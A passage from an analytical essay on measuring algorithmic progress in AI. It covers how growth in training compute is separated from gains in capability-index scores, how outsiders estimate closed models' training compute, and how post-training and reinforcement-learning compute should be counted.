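The effect on the residual is large, as comparing GPT-4 with o3 shows. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, about 2.1 years after GPT-4, and Epoch AI gives it as an example of the threefold limit. Its September score is 21 points higher than GPT-4's. At 8 points per OOM, the September slope for Llama 3.1, that is a rise in effective compute of 2.6 OOMs, or about 1.25 OOMs a year. Subtracting Epoch AI's general trend of 0.70 OOMs a year leaves a residual of about 3.5× a year. Subtracting a threefold rise over the whole period,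 which is only 0.23 OOMs a year, leaves more than 10× a year.

The next table applies three growth rates of training compute to the 26-fold yearly growth in effective compute. The last column gives training compute's share of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

| Growth of training compute | Basis | Residual | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | Largest language models since 2020 | 5× | 49% |
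| 3.5× a year | Spending and chip prices, with constant run length | 7× | 38% |
| 2× a year | Illustrative slowdown at the capability frontier | 13× | 21% |

The growth rate of 2 is a round number, somewhat higher than the evidence suggests for 2023 to 2025. With 1.55, the residual would be about 17. The table also holds approximately for the reasoning-model period, because 14 ECI points a year, converted at the November 2026 slope for Llama 3.1, is 25-fold annual growth in effective compute.

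So 5 is probably too high a rate to subtract for Ho and colleagues' period. Their central residual of 6 does not use this rate directly, but it could still miss the slowdown if compute grew least among the models without compute estimates.

#### Whether the slowdown lasted

Epoch AI attributes this to developers finding a better use for their limited compute. Post-training had used about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, so companies could scale it up many times over without adding much to the total. Epoch AI expected this to work for little more than another year, after which further gains would again require much larger training runs. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

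A shortage of chips also held companies back, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Josh You did not expect a pre-training run of that size before 2027.

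OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which led the ECI with a score of 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But without published compute figures for the leading models, the evidence for slow compute growth covers only roughly March 2023 to September 2025, and outsiders don't know whether fast growth resumed in 2026.

### Chip supply and the length of training runs

We can check any claimed rate against the physical factors that determine a training run's compute, which are how many chips it uses, how fast they are and how long they run. Epoch AI measured these factors for the ten largest models at each date since 2018. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, their speed by 1.41 and training time by 1.53. The product is about 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 that the same study found by measuring compute directly, because many models lack data on one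 or more factors.

For the five largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, with an interval from 1.3 to 1.5. This can't continue for long, because a developer is committed to the chips and methods it started with during a long run, while a competitor that starts later can use better ones and may overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and that the largest runs will reach this limit around 2027. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from a factor of 5 to about 3.6.

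Chip supply grows more slowly than the 5-fold trend. The computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations. The total stock of computing power, which also includes chips sold in earlier years, grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's more recent figure is 2.6-fold in one year.

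With chip capacity growing 2.5-fold a year and training time growing 1.4-fold, the compute used in the largest training run can grow 3.5-fold a year while using a constant share of the world's chips. Growth of 5-fold a year requires that share to rise 1.4-fold every year.

The largest developers can still increase their share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of it at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20%. If two companies started with a combined 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would reach about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production.

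OpenAI's own capacity grew fast enough to support a 5-fold trend. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts OpenAI's reported electrical capacity into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The total rose from about 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years.

These totals cover everything OpenAI does with its chips, including serving about a billion users, and the share used for research and training fell to roughly half in 2025. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research and training budget at about $5 billion for 2024 and a projected $9 billion for 2025, or 1.8 times as much. If each dollar bought 1.49 times as much compute, the total for research and training rose only about 2.7-fold. Most of that compute goes to experiments, so the final training runs could have grown faster or slower. A company's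 chip total therefore limits the size of its training runs but is weak evidence of their actual size.

The computing power of the largest AI data centre has also grown quickly, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026 the largest known site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If the whole site ran at 40% of its peak speed for 100 days, it would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is ten times Grok 4's training total and almost exactly the 5-fold trend's value for December 2026.

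A return to that trend and a continued slowdown are therefore both physically possible. Until developers disclose more, the same rise in the index during 2026 is compatible with a residual of either about 5 or about 13.

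## Estimating training compute for closed models

The companies that lead the ECI don't publish their best models' training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from prices, benchmark scores, the models' answers, remarks by staff or reports about chips. These estimates are used as F in the equation C = k × log F + b, so any error in them changes the residual.

### Parameters and training tokens

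When Epoch AI has enough information, it prefers to count training operations as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, because this requires no guess about how efficiently the chips ran. For a closed model, both numbers are secret. Two recent methods estimate N by questioning the model.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a closed model's parameter count from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can't deduce the year a small museum opened from other facts, so it has to store the answer in its parameters, which hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge each. Li tested 93 open models of known size on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of parameter count, so a closed model's size can be estimated from its accuracy. When Li predicted each open model's size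 from a line fitted to the others, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and the 90% interval was about a factor of 3 in either direction. Models that often refuse to answer appear smaller than they are.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates model size from famous texts instead. Almost every developer's training data includes books such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and larger models predict the next word in them more accurately. After calibrating the method on 19 open models, Nikolić calculated minimum sizes for 21 closed ones. Some developers' minimums rose steeply from one generation to the next, while others' stayed below a ceiling.

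Neither method gives the number of active parameters, which training compute depends on in a mixture-of-experts model. Li found that total parameters predict factual knowledge better than active parameters do. An outsider who knew a model's total size would still have to guess the fraction of parameters that is active and the number of training tokens. Suppose the 90% error is a factor of 3 for total size, 2 for the active fraction and 2 for tokens. If these errors are independent, the 90% error in the compute estimate is a factor of about 4.4.

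Knowledge tests have an advantage for measuring growth. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no clear sign that newer models know more facts than older ones of the same size, so better training recipes shouldn't make recent models look larger than they are. Compute estimates could still drift if developers activate a smaller fraction of their models' parameters each year.

### Chips, time and utilisation

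Reports about hardware allow a different calculation:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for data from other chips. Its worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 image model that OpenAI trained using about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at 30% utilisation the total is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

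Missing details can greatly change a compute estimate, even for a small model. MedBERT's developers reported that they trained the medical language model for a week on one V100, but not which numerical precision they used. Epoch AI calculates that the choice of precision could change the estimate by a factor of 4.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and another group's estimate. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and the run at 90 to 165 days.

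Epoch AI used these figures to work out the run's cost, but they can also be used to estimate its compute. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, the two low figures give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the two high figures give 5.7 × 10²⁶. The true range for these inputs is probably somewhat narrower, because the cluster size and the duration are unlikely to both be at the same extreme.

### Prices and statements by staff

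Staff sometimes reveal roughly what a model cost. Comments from Anthropic suggested that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $30 million would buy 15 million chip-hours, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's central estimate is 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ because the comments were so vague.

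Developers also sometimes state a closed model's training compute relative to another's. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, or 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right. But Inflection had already reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch AI used that figure for both Inflection models. When one estimate is calculated from another, the two can share an error, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

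A model's price gives a rough idea of its size, because a model with more active parameters costs more to run. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. GPT-4o's prices were $5 and $15. If prices were proportional to active parameters and both models trained on the same number of tokens, GPT-4.5 would have used 10 to 15 times as much training compute. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would fall between 1 × 10²⁶ and 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This roughly matches the range estimated from chips and training time, but both assumptions are doubtful.

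Serving speed is also evidence of a model's size, since a larger model usually generates text more slowly on the same hardware. But outsiders don't know which chips a company uses or how many requests it processes together. Li puts the uncertainty of size estimates from price and speed at a factor of 2 or more.

Staff remarks can also reveal gaps in other evidence. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the company had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single cluster had enough compute. Satellite images of one site could therefore miss some of the chips used for training.

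### Benchmark scores

When there is too little information for these methods, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from capability. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. One of the largest errors was for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP but was estimated to have used 4.6 × 10²⁴. It had reached its scores with less compute than the reference models would have needed, and the method counted this efficiency as extra compute.

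For the residual, this error is fatal. Suppose the reference models lie on the line C = k × log F + b₀, where b₀ is the quality of their recipe. The estimate for a closed model with score C is then:

estimated log F = (C − b₀) / k

A researcher would calculate the quality of the closed model's own recipe as b = C − k × log F. Substituting the estimate for log F gives b = C − (C − b₀) = b₀, so the closed model always appears to have the same recipe quality as the reference models, however good its recipe really is. If a researcher estimated training compute for every leading model this way from one fixed line, 26-fold yearly growth in effective compute would appear as 26-fold yearly growth in training compute. The residual would be 1, meaning no algorithmic progress.

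In practice the cancellation isn't exact, because Epoch AI fits separate curves to individual benchmarks rather than to the ECI. It also restricts the reference group to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, which makes the compute estimates more accurate for recent models. But this method still counts any algorithmic progress beyond the reference group as compute.

Epoch AI tells users to exclude compute estimates based on benchmark scores when analyzing how benchmark scores relate to compute. Its database records the method behind each estimate so that users can filter them, but filtering may not remove the problem entirely because some estimates combine methods. The estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, for example, uses both benchmark scores and hardware details.

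Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate training compute for some models. It made no such estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than the others, and algorithmic progress would have made its compute look too high. It also excludes reasoning models such as o1 and o3 because their scores depend partly on how much compute they use while answering.

Benchmark-based estimates can also be too low, as GPT-4.5 shows. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, among a group of models with benchmark-based estimates. That is about half of the lowest estimate from chips and training time, and a ninth of the highest. This is probably because GPT-4.5 scored poorly for the size of its training run, so fitting its scores to the benchmark curves gave too low a compute estimate. A researcher who used that estimate would not notice how inefficient the run was.

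### How errors change the growth rate

Epoch AI grades its database entries by how uncertain they are. The last column of the table shows how much the yearly residual changes if one of the two compute estimates in a 2.4-year comparison is off by the full width of its grade's uncertainty range.

| Grade | Error in either direction (90% interval) | Typical basis | Change in the yearly residual |
|---|---|---|---|
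| Confident | 3× | Reported figures, or few assumptions | 1.6× |
| Likely | 10× | Important details are ambiguous | 2.6× |
| Speculative | 31× | Plausible ranges for unreported details | 4.2× |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of an entry graded Speculative. A single grade covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, and it reflects the least certain of the three, so GPT-4's compute may be better known than its grade suggests.

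The last column follows from the formula for a yearly rate. If effective compute rises by a factor E over T years and training compute rises by a factor G, then:

yearly residual = (E / G)^(1/T)

An error in G has less effect on the annual residual when it is spread over several years. If G is off by a factor of 3 over 2.4 years, the annual residual is off by a factor of 3^(1/2.4), or about 1.6. Over a single year, the same error would change the residual by the full factor of 3.

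G, the growth in training compute, is one estimate divided by another, so an error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor cancels out. An error that changes over time does not. If the estimates were accurate at the start but only a third of the true value at the end, G would be a third of its true value and the residual would be 1.6 times too high.

This kind of drift could happen if an outsider keeps assuming 40% utilisation while engineers improve the real figure, or misses a shift towards mixture-of-experts models. It could also happen if the estimation method changes, for instance if older figures come from published parameter counts and newer ones from rumours about chips.

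Errors at both ends can also combine. If the estimate at each end has an independent 90% error of a factor of 3, G is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7 and the yearly residual by a factor of 1.9.

Fitting a trend through more models reduces the effect of random errors in the compute estimates, but it doesn't correct a drift that the estimates share. With 13 models spaced evenly over 2.4 years, a threefold error in the last estimate changes the yearly growth rate by a factor of 1.2, and an error in the middle one has no effect on it. If all 13 estimates have independent errors of a factor of 3, the yearly growth rate is still uncertain by a factor of about 1.5.

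### Did GPT-5 use less compute than GPT-4.5?

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out about five months earlier. If so, OpenAI broke its pattern of using about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Had the pattern continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer.

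The evidence on closed models' training compute was mostly indirect. Around September 2024, new ways of training reasoning models made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimated that a developer could then reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. Its example was a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, a developer could match it by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

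That showed OpenAI could have beaten GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run, but not that it had done so. OpenAI could instead have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought this unlikely because it would have required more experiments and more post-training data when OpenAI was short of time. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

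Epoch AI concluded that GPT-4.5's final training run "very likely" used more compute than GPT-5's, but gave no FLOP range for GPT-5. It thought that GPT-5 had probably taken more compute to develop when experiments were included.

The argument is plausible, but using it to calculate a residual would be partly circular. The tenfold saving in pre-training is itself an estimate of algorithmic progress. An analyst would be using that estimate to infer that GPT-5 had a small training run, then using the small run as evidence of fast algorithmic progress. Epoch AI also describes the estimate as rough, based on limited data and dependent on the benchmark.

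Epoch AI's Anson Ho roughly estimated GPT-5's training compute at about a fifth of Grok 4's. If Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁶. This is slightly below the range for GPT-4.5 estimated from chips and training time, which fits Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. But it is above the benchmark-based estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which would imply that GPT-5 used more.

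### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

The growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shows how much this uncertainty matters. OpenAI released them in March 2023 and August 2025, 2.4 years apart. On the September 2026 version of the ECI, Epoch AI scored them at 126.2 and 150.0, a gap of 23.8 points.

Converting the gap into effective compute requires an index slope. At 8 points per OOM, the September slope for Llama 3.1, the gap is about 3 OOMs. In a discussion of long coding tasks, a co-author of the AI Futures Model, a forecast of when AI will automate coding and AI research, put the difference between the two models at 4 OOMs. That estimate did not come from the ECI, but it would correspond to a slope of about 6 points per OOM. This is plausible for models of this size, since the Llama 3.1 slope fell below 5 between its two largest models.

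The table gives the yearly residual for both conversions, with GPT-5's training compute assumed to be from one to ten times GPT-4's.

| GPT-5's compute relative to GPT-4's | Residual with 4 OOMs of effective compute | Residual with 3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46× a year | 18× a year |
| 3 times | 29× a year | 11× a year |
| 5 times | 24× a year | 9× a year |
| 10 times | 18× a year | 7× a year |

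In the first row, none of the growth comes from training compute, so the residual is 10^(4/2.4), or 46 times a year. If GPT-5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, compute accounts for one of the four OOMs, and the remaining three give a residual of 10^(3/2.4), or 18 times a year.

A tenfold uncertainty in GPT-5's compute therefore changes the yearly residual by a factor of 2.6. Choosing between 3 and 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute has the same effect, because that is also a tenfold difference. Ho's comparison with Grok 4 suggests the row for 5 times, where the residual is a factor of 9 to 24 per year.

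GPT-4's score is also uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the gap to GPT-5 could be about 20 to 29 points. With equal training compute and a slope of 8 points per OOM, this range alone gives a residual between 11 and 33 times a year. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch AI uses it to fix the scale.

All the values in the table are higher than Ho and colleagues' central estimate of a factor of 6 per year, though the lowest is only slightly above it. But comparing two models is a poor way to estimate a trend. GPT-4 kept its lead for about a year, so starting with a different model would give a different rate. The comparison also includes the one-time jump that came with reasoning models.

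### Models without an estimate

Many models have no usable compute estimate. For 2023, Epoch AI counted 70 notable models with their own pre-training runs but knew the training compute of only 44. The gap is worse among recent leading models. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which set ECI records.

That list stops in mid-2025, so it includes none of the models that set records in 2026. These were GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 in the first half of the year, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in the autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published training compute for any of them. By late November, 70 models scored higher than GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's results page, *GPT-5*.

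Leaving out models without compute estimates lowers the residual because the gaps have grown over time. GPT-4 has an estimate, but most of its successors at the top of the index do not, so the sample loses its best training recipes mainly at the end of the period. If efficient models were missing to the same extent in every year, the remaining models would have worse recipes on average, but those recipes could still improve at the right rate.

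OpenAI's o3 scored almost the same as Grok 4 and came out three months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that o3 used at most three times GPT-4's training compute, which is only about an eighth of Grok 4's. The growth from GPT-4 to o3 gives an algorithmic residual of more than 10 times a year. A researcher who had to leave out o3 and use Grok 4 instead would get only 3.3 times a year.

Leaving out models such as o3 can raise the estimated rate of efficiency improvement in studies of catch-up progress, because these studies start from the first model to reach a capability level. Without o3, Grok 4 appears to be the first model to score about 147. GPT-5 matched it a month later with about a fifth of the compute, which compounds to an impossible 5¹², or 244 million times a year. But o3 had already reached that level in April with less compute than GPT-5's estimated 10²⁶ FLOP, so including it removes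 the sudden improvement.

The short interval also inflates the yearly rate. A fivefold fall in compute over 2.4 years is a rate of about 2 times a year, but annualizing the same fall over one month means raising it to the twelfth power, along with any error in the compute estimates. If Grok 4's estimate were three times too high, GPT-5's real saving would be a factor of 1.7 instead of 5, and the yearly rate would drop from 244 million to about 460.

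## Deciding how to count post-training

The size of the residual would depend on which stages of training a researcher counts, even with exact compute figures for every leading model. Benchmark scores come from finished models, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Compute figures mostly cover pre-training, because developers publish little about the later stages. When post-training improves a model, the index rises but the compute term barely changes, so the gain is counted in the residual.

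If training compute includes only pre-training, the residual contains both the ideas behind post-training, such as rewarding a model for solving problems step by step, and the compute used to apply them. Mixing the two did little harm while post-training used about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, but at least one developer now uses more compute on further training than its base model's pre-training took.

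Published estimates have the same mismatch. Ho and colleagues' 2025 index paper and the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues use the scores of finished models, so they capture some gains from post-training, but their compute data mostly reflect pre-training, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho notes.

### Three ways to do the subtraction

The simplest convention is to subtract growth in pre-training compute only. The residual then covers every other source of capability growth, including any increase in the post-training budget.

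Another option is to add up the compute from every training stage and subtract the growth in that total. The residual is then closer to what the term "algorithmic progress" suggests, which is the gain from a better recipe for a given total of training compute.

It is also possible to treat post-training compute as a separate input with its own slope:

C = k × log F_pre + s × log F_post + b

F_pre and F_post are the compute used in pre-training and post-training, k is the usual index slope, and s is the number of points gained per order of magnitude (OOM) of post-training compute. The residual is the growth of b, divided by k, and it excludes the estimated effect of enlarging either stage.

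Suppose a company's pre-training compute rises from 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, its post-training compute rises from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the index implies that effective compute has grown 20-fold. Pre-training compute grew 1.5-fold, which leaves a residual of 20 / 1.5, or about 13. Total training compute grew from 1.01 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 2.5-fold, which leaves a residual of about 8.

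The separate-term calculation also needs values for k and s. The September 2026 slope for Llama 3.1 gives a k of 8 points per OOM, so a 20-fold rise in effective compute corresponds to 10.4 index points. The larger pre-training run accounts for 1.4 of those points. The hundredfold rise in post-training compute is two OOMs, so it accounts for 2 × s.

There is little evidence on s. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, a figure that almost certainly covers only reinforcement learning, and scored 4.4 points higher on Epoch AI's September index. If the extra compute produced the whole rise, s is 4.4. If o3 also had a better recipe or a better base model, s is lower. The table includes a value of 2 to show how much a lower s changes the results.

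| What is subtracted | Growth attributed to compute | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute only | 1.5× | 13× |
| All training compute | 2.5× | 8× |
| Both stages separately, s = 2 | 4.7× | 4× |
| Both stages separately, s = 4.4 | 19× | 1.1× |

The same company in the same year could therefore have a residual of 13 or almost no algorithmic progress at all.

The all-compute figure is much higher than the last row because adding up FLOP treats them as equally valuable in either stage. That is a poor assumption while post-training is small. Epoch AI judged that the methods behind reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If post-training starts at a hundredth of pre-training, tripling it raises the total by only 2%. The all-compute convention then attributes only that 2% to compute and leaves nearly a threefold gain in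 the residual, even if the developer changed only the size of the post-training run.

Adding up all training compute is still the most practical choice where the figures exist, since it requires no estimate of s. Ho uses this convention for a personal best guess that training efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. But Ho also says there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out how fast it has grown.

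#### The two stages affect each other

The formula with a separate term assumes that a tenfold increase in post-training compute adds the same number of points to any base model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found otherwise in chess experiments. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles.

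Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, models with more pre-training started higher and improved faster. The gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model tested on mathematics. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes a similar effect in a commercial coding model, where better pre-training led to better results after reinforcement learning.

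Part of the gain therefore comes from combining the two stages. If a company enlarges both at once, dividing the joint effect between them requires an arbitrary rule. Experiments could measure the joint effect, but only a developer could afford to run them on models near the frontier.

#### Whether post-training is a kind of efficiency

A more basic objection is that post-training shouldn't be converted into compute at all. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, lists reinforcement learning among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". On this view, post-training lets a model do new things, so it is misleading to describe it as a saving in pre-training compute.

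A small model with reinforcement learning can match a much larger one without it, and the difference in size is then a good measure of the compute saved. This works if the larger model could reach the same score. For difficult mathematics or long programming tasks, perhaps no feasible amount of pre-training would have been enough without reinforcement learning.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, provide a concrete example of the difficulty. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning and found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

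R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems solved after using compute C, and R₀ is the share solved at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Many changes to the training method mainly altered how fast the model approached its ceiling. These are easy to express as compute, because the old method would have reached the same score with a longer run. Other changes raised the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, for instance, raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the fitted curve, the old method would never reach 0.61. But ceilings also rose with model size, so a larger base model might reach it, and the gain may still have an equivalent in pre-training compute.

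### How much compute reinforcement learning uses

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and the training system adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Each step takes compute. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, recommends reporting how much compute a run uses for each step, along with the total.

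Counting only the model updates would miss more than half the cost of reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Generating attempts took 43.8% of that cost, updating the model took 43.5% and grading took 12.7%, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

Chip-hours are also harder to convert into FLOP for post-training than for pre-training, because chips work less efficiently when a model is generating text. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, a chip performs half as many operations per hour in reinforcement learning as in pre-training.

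The next table gives some of the few public figures for reinforcement learning. For Composer 2.5, it covers further training as a whole.

| Model | Compute or cost | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | About 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Less than 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10²³ FLOP | Less than 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 chip-hours | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ FLOP (outside estimate) | About 20% |
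| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $2.6 million | Not known |
| Composer 2.5 | Not known | Nearly 6 times as much |

The figures for Phi-4-reasoning, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1 come from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. Its estimate for Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, illustrates the method. Training ran for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each. If attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, the model generated about 460 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

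Phi-4-reasoning and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra are poor guides to how much reinforcement learning frontier models use. Their developers first fine-tuned them on worked solutions from other reasoning models, so these two models needed less reinforcement learning.

The two DeepSeek figures are hard to reconcile, although R1-Zero and R1 started from the same base model. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have about the same peak speed as H100s. At 5–20% utilisation, that is 2 × 10²² to 7 × 10²² FLOP, at most about a tenth of the estimate for R1. R1 was trained differently, so its compute could differ somewhat, but the outside estimate was probably too high. If the figures for such a well-documented reasoning model differ this much, estimates for closed models must be very uncertain.

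#### Growth in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement-learning compute grew extremely fast at first. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, used ten times as much as o1, and Khatri and colleagues report a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up post-training tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year.

Such growth was possible only because it started from so low a base. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies were still spending little on this stage and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for "huge gains". He expected spending to rise to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

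By 2026, some developers were spending most of their compute on later training. The clearest case is Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its Composer models on top of other companies' open models. For Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold from the previous version, and post-training took more compute than pre-training the base model, according to the digital agency Digital Applied. Creeta reports in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* that about 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute went into Cursor's own further training.

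That 85% includes more than reinforcement learning, because Cursor first continues ordinary next-token training on a code-heavy mix of text. A researcher could reasonably count this step as pre-training or post-training. Adding up the compute from all stages avoids the choice, but under the other two conventions the residual depends on it.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that Composer 2 and 2.5 started from the same pre-trained model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If only pre-training compute is counted, the two models used the same amount, so the entire improvement is classed as algorithmic. Some of the improvement was algorithmic, since Cursor introduced a more precise form of feedback and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. But Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 for longer, and no public information separates these effects.

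The same may be true of OpenAI on a larger scale. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base model, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. If so, pre-training compute did not grow while OpenAI's best index score rose from 129 to at least 150. The report is hard to check, and Epoch AI considers it very possible that o3 started from a later model, GPT-4.1.

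### How much reasoning models gained

The ECI rises 14 points a year with reasoning models included and 6 points a year without them. At 8 points per OOM, that difference multiplies the yearly growth factor of effective compute by ten.

Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models also started higher, about 5 points above the line for other models when OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. By the end of February 2025 the gap was about 8 points, equivalent to roughly ten times as much training compute.

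The two trends mostly cover different periods, however, since the non-reasoning trend runs from March 2023 to February 2025. For simplicity, Epoch AI also counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. So any other improvement in 2025 and 2026, such as better pre-training data, adds to the apparent effect of reasoning.

Comparing a reasoning model with the model it came from avoids this problem. Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried this in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, August 2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They then used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the reasoning model's likely base.

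Comparing o1 with GPT-4o gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Other OpenAI pairs and two mathematics benchmarks gave gains on the order of 10. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a similar central estimate, with a range of 1 to 100.

Ho and Berg believe the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their base models. *How well does RL scale*, an essay on the returns to reinforcement learning, puts the increase at about 1%. Counting this extra compute makes little difference, since even a 20% increase would only reduce a tenfold gain to about 8.3-fold. Whether to count it became important only when developers scaled up post-training.

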